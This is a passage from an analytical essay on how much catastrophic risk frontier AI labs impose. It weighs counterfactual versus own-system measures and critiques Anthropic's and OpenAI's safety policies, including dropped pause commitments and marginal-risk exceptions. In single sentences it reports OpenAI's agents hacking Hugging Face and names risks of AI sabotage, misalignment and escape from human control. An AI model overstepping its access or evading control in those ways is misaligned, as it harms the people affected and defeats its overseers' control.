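| Counterfactual difference | −7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Proximate-cause probability | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Proportional share | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Shapley value | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| Stand-alone risk | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The counterfactual difference combines two effects. Half the time, the entrant takes the rival's place, which removes 7.5 points. The other half of the time, the rival wins with a system that the race has made more dangerous, which adds *induced risk*, meaning risk that a developer adds through its effect on what others do:

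Counterfactual difference = −7.5 + (*r* − 30) ÷ 2

If *r* is 60%, induced risk is 15 points and the counterfactual difference is +7.5 points. The entrant's probability of being the proximate cause is 7.5% in every column, because it wins half the time with the same system in each.

The 45% threshold depends on the other numbers. An entrant with only a one-in-four chance of winning displaces the rival less often, so it raises total risk once *r* passes 35%. The entrant may also have to hurry, and if that raises its own risk from 15% to 20%, the threshold falls from 45% to 40% and the entrant's proximate-cause probability rises to 10%.

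For real companies, nobody knows what *r* is, and Anthropic may have lowered it. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, described several ways this could happen. A leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. If being responsible helps it recruit better people, competitors come under pressure to behave better too. It can also use its own models to gather evidence about the dangers. If all this cut the rival's risk to 24%, total risk would be 19.5% and the counterfactual difference −10.5 points. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, its president and co-founder, but that doesn't make the mechanisms implausible.

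A counterfactual difference is hard to estimate even for one person. In the LessWrong discussion of whether Anthropic should stop, one commenter described giving up work on AI capabilities about ten years earlier, after having several good ideas years before they became common. If they had continued, they might have carried out those ideas badly, or they might have sped OpenAI up by 2% by asking people good questions at lunch. An estimate for a company also has to cover how its competitors, investors and regulators would have behaved without it.

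### Risk that runs through a rival's choices

When *r* is 60%, 15 points of the total risk exist only because the entrant made its rival hurry. The entrant may not be responsible for those points, since the rival could have taken its time. Lawyers call someone in the rival's position an *intervening agent*, a person whose act comes between someone else's act and the harm. Hart and Honoré, who proposed the idea behind the NESS test, thought that an intervening agent who freely and deliberately brings about the harm normally breaks the chain of causation. For example, a burglar who uses a neighbour's ladder breaks the chain that began when the neighbour left it outside.

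Unlike the burglar, the rival would cause a catastrophe through carelessness rather than on purpose, and the entrant could have predicted that carelessness. An illegal road race is a closer comparison, and American courts have disagreed about whether one racer is criminally responsible when the other's driving kills someone. In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), Pennsylvania's highest court overturned the manslaughter conviction of a man whose opponent had died while trying to overtake him. In *State v. McFadden* (1982), Iowa's highest court upheld the conviction of a driver whose opponent had swerved into another car, killing himself and a six-year-old passenger in that car. McFadden's own car hadn't touched either vehicle. Most of the people endangered by a race between AI companies are like the child, because they never agreed to take part.

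A rival's free choice to hurry doesn't clearly relieve the entrant of responsibility for the induced risk, although the rival is responsible too. It seems to matter whether the entrant could foresee that the rival would hurry, and whether the entrant did anything to provoke or prevent that.

A lab also has to treat its rival's choices consistently. If it claims credit for displacing a rival that would have built anyway, it is treating the rival's behaviour as predictable, so it can't disown the induced risk on the grounds that the rival acted freely. When *r* is 60%, a lab that counted only the displacement would report a 7.5-point reduction in risk, although it had raised total risk by 7.5 points.

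A constraint could instead count induced risk without crediting displacement. The entrant's figure would then be 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 points, which exceeds a 15% limit, although its proximate-cause probability alone would not. The lab would answer for making its rival more dangerous but get no credit for replacing it, which may seem unfair. But Barry and Cullity defend a similar asymmetry for greenhouse gases. They deny that people can offset their own emissions by paying others not to emit. If they are right, a lab that makes its rivals safer does something good but does not reduce the risk it imposes itself.

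### Carlsmith's two judgements

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used both kinds of measure in a November 2025 essay explaining why he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He tentatively thought that Anthropic is good for the world in expectation. He considered it unusually likely to do certain useful things that leading AI companies are well placed to do, such as publishing safety research on the most advanced models and supporting the right regulation. He judged that this outweighed its part in intensifying the race, speeding up AI progress and developing risky systems. When he imagined the industry with and without Anthropic, he felt worse about the version without it.

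That is a judgement about a counterfactual difference, though it covers the company's benefits as well as the risk. Carlsmith acknowledged how uncertain it is, since the thought experiment requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. He also warned that the exercise might mislead because Anthropic employs so many safety researchers. Without Anthropic, they would presumably still work on safety, perhaps in governments, nonprofits or other companies, where some of them might do more good. He was also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business.

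In the same essay, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of "causing or playing an important role in" human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly. He also thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. These claims don't depend on what would happen without Anthropic. The chance of causing extinction is close to the probability that Anthropic is the proximate cause. Playing an important role is broader, and could include producing a method that another company's fatal system uses, or making that company hurry.

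The two judgements are compatible, as the even race shows, but they could lead to different conclusions about whether Anthropic may continue. Carlsmith argued that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, don't currently justify the risk of any company building it. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. If he is right, a constraint that ignored rivals' likely actions would forbid Anthropic from building superintelligence, no matter how much safer its system was than theirs.

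Carlsmith disclosed his plan to accept shares in Anthropic as a conflict of interest. His judgement that the company might cause extinction goes against that interest. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key staff who remained there also publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

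### Compared with what?

"Without Anthropic" could refer to several different worlds. Suppose competition has already raised the rival's risk to 50%. If the safer lab carries on as it is, total risk is (15 + 50) ÷ 2 = 32.5%. Here are four alternatives, again with invented numbers:

- The lab never entered. The rival builds alone, with a risk of 30%.
- The lab quits quietly now. The rival relaxes a little, but it keeps some of the habits it formed during the race, so its risk is 40%.
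- The lab quits publicly, with a warning that alarms governments and the rival's staff. The rival's risk falls to 25%.
- The lab stays and builds more slowly. It reduces its own risk to 10% but wins only 40% of the time, and the rival's risk eases to 45%. Total risk is 40% × 10 + 60% × 45 = 31%.

| Baseline | Total risk in that case (%) | Counterfactual difference of carrying on (points) |
|---|---|---|
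| Never entered | 30 | +2.5 |
| Quits quietly | 40 | −7.5 |
| Quits publicly | 25 | +7.5 |
| Builds more slowly | 31 | +1.5 |

The lab's defenders could point out that total risk would be higher if it quietly quit, while its critics could point to any of the other three comparisons, and the two sides might agree on every fact. The proximate-cause probability of carrying on is 7.5 points whichever baseline they use. But it does depend on which option the lab chooses, since building more slowly would reduce it to 4 points and either way of quitting would reduce it to zero.

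A board deciding what to do next can ignore the world in which the company never existed, because it can no longer choose that world. That world is the right comparison for judging the founders' decision to start the company. Choosing a comparison is harder for a constraint on the lab's contribution to risk. If quitting quietly would be so dangerous partly because the lab entered the race, that danger can't excuse its entry, though it may still be a good reason not to quit quietly now.

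Ben and Neel, who argued about Anthropic under Samin's post, also disagreed about what would happen if it shut down. Neel didn't expect other labs to change much. Ben asked when anyone had last closed a multi-billion-dollar business for ethical reasons, let alone because it might cause extinction. He predicted that the announcement would do a lot of good by frightening many people, including employees of the other companies. Karnofsky told Wiblin that rivals would be delighted, because they would see a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting people who want to be at the frontier. Karnofsky and Ben could both be right, if executives and the public react differently.

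Karnofsky has also said what he would do if he ran such a company. If its AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would refuse to be part of it. If he were unsure whether the AI was dangerous, he would decide based on what a pause could achieve. Announcing one might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh and continue the race. So he judges the uncertain case by the counterfactual effect of pausing, but when the danger is clear he accepts something more like a limit on what his own company may build.

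In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision shows that a slower and probably safer option was available. If Anthropic had started training on schedule, it would have been natural to compare the risk with that of waiting six weeks, rather than with the risk in a world without Anthropic.

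Six weeks may also be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would probably take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would need an international agreement. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. As in Ben's argument, a public pause would change what others do, but Lifland wants much more than one company to pause.

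### Would like-minded labs stop too?

If two labs have similar leaders who read the same research and reason in the same way, they will probably reach the same decision, even if neither influences the other. A board that considers only the effects of its own decision may overlook this. Some decision theorists think an agent should take it into account by asking what would happen if everyone who reasons similarly did the same. On that approach, a lab that decides to join the race should expect labs that reason similarly to join for the same reasons.

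Suppose the rival is certain to race if the safer lab does, and has a chance *c* of staying out if the safer lab stays out. If the rival's risk is 30% with or without competition, total risk is 22.5% when both race and 30% × (1 − *c*) when the safer lab stays out. Staying out is better if *c* is above 25%. The correlation between the two labs' decisions doesn't have to be very strong, because there is no danger if both stay out.

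Carlsmith rejected this argument because some current and potential developers profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would race even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the relevant way, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a decision for them. Karnofsky made the same point to Wiblin. He accepted the general moral idea, which he thinks is right for something like littering, but he saw very little correlation between his leaving the race and others leaving it. Even if everyone who shared his worries avoided AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, and he thought the result would be worse on balance.

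A developer that is determined to race does weaken the argument from correlation, but it doesn't make correlation irrelevant. Add a third lab that will race whatever the others do. Suppose either rival's system has a 50% risk if it faces competition and a 30% risk if it doesn't, and each lab in the race has the same chance of winning. If all three race, total risk is (15 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 38%. If only the safer lab stays out, it is 50%. If the like-minded rival stays out too, the determined lab builds alone and total risk is 30%. Therefore

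Total risk if the safer lab stays out = 50% − 20% × *c*

Staying out is now better only if *c* is above about 58%, up from 25%. But the like-minded labs can still do some good by leaving, because the determined lab then no longer has to hurry.

People disagree about how many developers are determined to race. One commenter under Samin's post thought that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, AGI could take 5 to 10 years longer to build, because everyone else is either following them or pursuing dead ends. The commenter's example was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Many people had been experimenting with the idea, but others put vast resources into it only after OpenAI released o1. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such a short lead makes 5 to 10 years look optimistic, but it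 doesn't refute the estimate, since companies that copy a leader can stay closer to it than they could by working alone.

There is also some evidence that the leaders of AI companies think more alike than Karnofsky suggested in 2025. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay continues the call for a slowdown that he published in September 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the November essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), has a section titled "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". A company that wants everyone to slow down may not be willing to stop alone, but companies that all want a slowdown may at least be able to agree on one.

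Coxon said that many people at Anthropic had accepted that the race was happening and concluded that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. If employees at several companies reason like this, each group treats the others' behavior as fixed, even though they are all following the same argument.

### What the critics object to

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. The signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They object that the company is racing to be the first to build AI capable of improving itself, while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while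 quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it.

The signatories probably don't share an estimate of the risk, and they could hardly agree on what it would be without Anthropic. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include AI safety researchers as well as accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that they "disagree on almost everything". Their main charge is that Anthropic is reckless, given what it is building and what it knows about the danger. The relevant measure for that charge is the risk from Anthropic's own system, so a signatory could make it and consistently believe that the world would be more dangerous without the company.

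The statement doesn't show that Anthropic imposes more risk than its rivals, and its preamble says those rivals are racing too. It singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. The organisers likewise complain about the contrast between Anthropic's branding and its conduct in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). This contrast is mainly a reason to blame Anthropic more.

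Two of the accusations also bear on the company's counterfactual difference. If Anthropic has lobbied to weaken safety bills, as the Center alleges, it has done less good through regulation than its defenders hope. If its reputation for safety attracts money and talent that would otherwise have stayed out of the race, its presence speeds up the race.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded employees to leave all the leading AI companies (Bengio 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, particularly employees' access to information and resources, but asks them to consider whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. That question is agent-relative because it concerns what each employee takes part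 in, regardless of what would happen without them.

Bengio also argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that organisations trying to build safer AI, including his own nonprofit, LawZero, need people and time. This argument depends on the counterfactual difference that an employee makes, which could favour either leaving or staying. If departures raised the safer lab's own risk from 15% to 25%, total risk in the even race would rise by 5 points, and the people who left would have to remove at least that much risk elsewhere to offset it. Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because LawZero competes with the companies for staff.

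Carlsmith replies to this kind of appeal that the difference an employee makes isn't the same as the difference the company makes. He accepts that someone who joins a harmful institution should, as a first approximation, expect to strengthen whatever it does. But he thinks some people do good inside organisations he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and that they are morally right to work there.

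Bengio also rejects the argument that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each American company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He believes that no country or company is ready to build AI safely, and he writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that sets a limit of zero. Any developer whose system might cause a catastrophe would exceed this limit on every measure of the system's own risk. But if the limit applied to how much a developer raises total risk compared with its absence, one that displaced a more dangerous rival would still comply.

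Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they are willing to hold a system back when something looks wrong, so it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Where many companies can build powerful AI, he thinks *how* they build it matters enormously. This is a good reply to anyone who treats all developers as equally dangerous, and it relies on the risk from each company's own system. But the same reasoning allows Anthropic to be compared with a more careful version of itself, which is less flattering than a comparison with a careless rival.

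In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. The argument about authoritarian states relies on a counterfactual difference. But he adds that if Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". A company guided only by its counterfactual difference couldn't promise that, because it would have to continue with an unsafe system whenever it expected a rival's to be worse.

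## Anthropic's change from its own models' risk to the whole field's risk

Amodei made his promise to stop in an essay, but Anthropic's formal commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, first published in September 2023. The early versions mainly limited the danger from Anthropic's own models. Since February 2026, the company has argued that the danger from the whole industry is what matters, and it now promises to delay only in situations that depend on its competitors.

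### From an emergency exception to a competitor exception

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it replaced them. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if they weren't ready. This rule is close to a limit on stand-alone risk or proximate-cause probability, because it depends on what Anthropic's own model can do and how well Anthropic has secured it. The 2023 version made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Some philosophers allow a similar exception to moral constraints when breaking them is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

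In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception, which it kept in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company still committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

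In the emergency, loosening the rules was supposed to help prevent a catastrophe. The 2024 exception required only that loosening them would make little difference. This counterfactual argument has the same weakness as in the case of the two labs with a shared flaw, because each developer can use the other's conduct to justify its own.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the main reason: the total risk depends on many developers, and from society's point of view, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the world could become less safe,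 because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

In its February announcement, Anthropic gave further reasons. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies hadn't settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might not be able to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible"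 and thinks developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

These further reasons don't by themselves justify carrying on. If a developer can't tell whether its model is safe, or can't make it safe enough, a limit on the model's own risk requires it to wait. Anthropic's conclusion depends on its claim about the ecosystem, that pausing could make the world more dangerous. This is a stronger claim than the 2024 exception needed, which was only that going ahead would add little risk. In the earlier examples, the safer lab that was certain to displace its rival would have increased the danger by stopping, but neither of the labs with the shared flaw would have. Anthropic therefore needs evidence of what its rivals would do if it paused, not just evidence that they are careless.

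In the introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic says its previous policy limited its own models' risk whether or not other developers did the same. That overlooks the 2024 exception. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change by the Anthropic employee whom Wiblin had interviewed the previous year, is more accurate. Karnofsky says the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He expected some readers to be upset anyway, because it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but a weaker one to the complaint that it let people believe it had made one.

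GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also thought that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company wouldn't follow in practice. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is a serious concern for anyone who defends the change by its effect on total risk. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first, stricter one, and they may follow the looser version too. In the even race between the safer lab and its rival, each percentage point added to the rival's risk adds half a point to total risk, so a change that raised the rival's risk from 30% to 36% would add 3 points.

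### Marginal and absolute risk in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In version 3.4, Anthropic defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that "the risks imposed by our systems in particular are relatively lower" given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The definition covers both the claim that Anthropic adds little risk and the claim that it makes the world safer.

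The word "unavoidably" needs some justification. Anthropic can't directly control its competitors, but they may create some of their risk in response to what it does. A marginal analysis that assumed this risk would exist anyway would credit Anthropic with displacing risk it had helped to create.

For some purposes, Anthropic uses a baseline that doesn't depend on what competitors release. One threshold in version 3.4 of its policy concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The policy compares such a model with what a weapons team could do otherwise, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release of a dangerous model in 2026 therefore doesn't make Anthropic's model look less capable. A marginal risk analysis instead uses today's competing models as the baseline.

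Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if its marginal contribution is fairly small. But it uses "absolute" in more than one way. When it describes the earlier policy, it means the risk from its own models. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months. In the first, *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, "absolute" risk is what the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. "Marginal" risk there means what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems.

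These quantities can differ greatly. When the safer lab and its rival both run their systems, and the systems fail independently, the safer lab's system has a 15% risk and adds 10.5 points to a total of 40.5%, as before. If both labs were like the safer lab, the total would be 100% − 85% × 85%, or about 27.8%, which is the absolute risk in the February sense.

The February definition of absolute risk works like the principle of acting only in ways that would be good if everyone did the same. It has an advantage over marginal risk because a company can't reduce its figure by pointing to a careless competitor. But it doesn't measure how much danger the world is in, since a company with excellent safeguards could report a low absolute risk while its rivals were close to causing a catastrophe.

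Anthropic must provide more information if it concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. Its report then has to cover four additional topics:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, as far as it knows
- what part those comparisons played in its assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or advancing further
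- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve each report before sharing it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an outside body that can appoint some of the directors. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

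This prevents the chief executive from quietly using competitors as an excuse, as long as someone recognises the excuse as a major one. The policy gives no test for what counts as major, and it lets the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgement calls about how to interpret it. It also sets no level of risk above which the board and the Trust must refuse. Anthropic could declare its models very dangerous, cover all four topics, get both approvals and carry on. To be a constraint, the policy would have to rule out some risks however well the company explained them. Approval by directors and trustees is also not consent from the people at risk, though it is better than leaving the decision to two executives.

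### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic makes firmer promises in Appendix A of the policy. Most of them concern "highly capable" models, which are models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason.

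If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. In that case, it has to match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk. If a competitor only introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

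The table applies the promises to delay to invented numbers. In this example, Anthropic's model has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only one company ends up running a highly capable system. If Anthropic goes ahead, it is that company. If it waits, a competitor takes its place, if there is one.

| Competitor | Anthropic's proximate-cause probability (%) | Counterfactual difference (points) | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
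|---|---|---|---|
| None close | 15 | +15 | Yes |
| Careful, with a 1% risk | 15 | +14 | Yes |
| Careless, with a 30% risk | 15 | −15 | No |

Anthropic's own model is equally dangerous in all three rows, so a limit on that danger would give the same answer in each. The answer changes only when a careless competitor makes the counterfactual difference negative. Anthropic promises to delay when it can't say that someone else would impose a similar risk anyway. It therefore measures absolute risk to decide what it must disclose, but uses something much closer to counterfactual difference to decide when it must delay.

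However, Appendix A follows that measure only roughly. If Anthropic's system and the careless competitor's system would both run, with independent failures, Anthropic would add 10.5 points of risk, but it still makes no promise to delay. One careless company is enough to free Anthropic from any commitment to delay, even if four others are careful. Uncertainty also favours going ahead. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that no competitor is close and a 20% chance that the careless one is. Its expected counterfactual difference is 80% × 15 − 20% × 15 = 9 points, but an 80% chance may not count as clear evidence. Such evidence may be hard to get, because companies don't always announce their best models. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best public model and that it didn't plan to release.

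A delay might also be short. If Anthropic were four months ahead, it might have to wait four months, but once a competitor caught up it could proceed with a model that was no safer. A four-month wait is a small concession if Lifland is right that getting the risk very low would probably take many years.

Conditional promises have an advantage over a plain promise to pause, because a lab that always pauses when its model is unsafe may lose the lead to a rival that doesn't. Under Appendix A, a competitor that makes its own system safe can expect Anthropic to match it, so it has less reason to fear losing the race by being careful. But if two equally advanced labs both adopted Appendix A while their models were unsafe, neither would be in the lead and neither would face only careful competitors. Neither would have to pause first, and both could go ahead without breaking a promise. On Parfit's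 1984 view, they would still be acting wrongly together. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

### What the Risk Reports concluded

In its February report, Anthropic considered four threats. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The report's summary gives one overall rating per threat rather than separate ratings for marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because continuing that work kept it in a position to do useful things.

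Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against their intended goals in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that the company again considered both absolute and marginal risk, also rated the risks from automated research and weapons as low, and again found that its work passed the cost-benefit test.

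If these ratings are right, Anthropic hasn't yet needed to excuse its conduct by saying that others would do the same anyway. If the risk would be low even in an industry full of companies like Anthropic, then the risk Anthropic adds is also low, leaving aside dangerous combinations of products and Anthropic's effects on rivals. The extra topics and approvals apply only when the industry-wide risk from such systems is high, so these reports didn't test them.

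The ratings are hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, and he would be inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. He reports that Anthropic's high-end estimate for an attack with a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19 is about 1 in 50 per decade, while other estimates go as low as 1 in 20,000. Anyone setting a limit on risk would need to specify which of these figures counts, and whether the limit applies to one developer or to everyone.

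Anthropic also now says that its February rating of "very low" should have been "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the error also counts against relying heavily on marginal risk. Measuring it requires Anthropic to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, and it was wrong about its own for almost a year.

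The August report also discusses how Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz, other developers train models on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude or use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's discoveries spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. He adds that competitors push harder when they fall behind, and he thinks this effect on OpenAI is large. All of these effects belong in Anthropic's counterfactual difference, but a comparison of one company's models with another's could easily miss them. Anthropic counts the example it sets, its safety research and its support for some safety laws as offsetting benefits. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of these claims but notes that the company can't be objective about whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

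### Outside reviews and the threshold

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. In May 2026 it published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, one of the report as METR originally received it and one that anticipated changes to the public version (METR, 2026). For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubts the method but agrees that the risk is low.

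METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might plausibly already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from its published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

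Readers can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since helping rivals could raise total risk, but it also means competition limits what the public can learn about the risk from Anthropic's own models.

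Crossing the threshold would make a model "highly capable", the level that concerns Anthropic most, and Appendix A would apply. But it probably wouldn't trigger either of Anthropic's promises to delay. Clear evidence that no competitor is close would be hard to get, because Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be just as hard to show that every competitor can make a strong safety argument, especially after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

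Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself, clarifying it in April 2026 and revising it on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays constant or slows. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its former speed, the threshold would not be crossed even though the tools had doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible reason to watch the actual pace, but Anthropic chose a historical baseline here after choosing a counterfactual one for its own contribution to risk.

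Mowshowitz accepts that rules can sometimes become more lenient, but argues that the bar for changing them should be much higher, especially when a company is about to cross a threshold. He now expects Anthropic and other leading companies to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with what look like good decisions so far about which models to release. But if-then commitments were meant to settle the response before a company had a strong interest in finding reasons to continue.

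In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3's abandonment of unilateral commitments among complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also replied that Anthropic had made other costly decisions for safety, such as strong filters against biological misuse, and that it can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. The last point is an argument about total risk and might be right, but it would also count against pausing at almost any time, because a company that pauses for long enough leaves the frontier.

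## Rules that let a lab relax safeguards when a rival has weaker ones

Like Anthropic, OpenAI takes its competitors into account in its safety rules. In April 2025, it added a section called "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to deploy one until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development.

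The added section applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it

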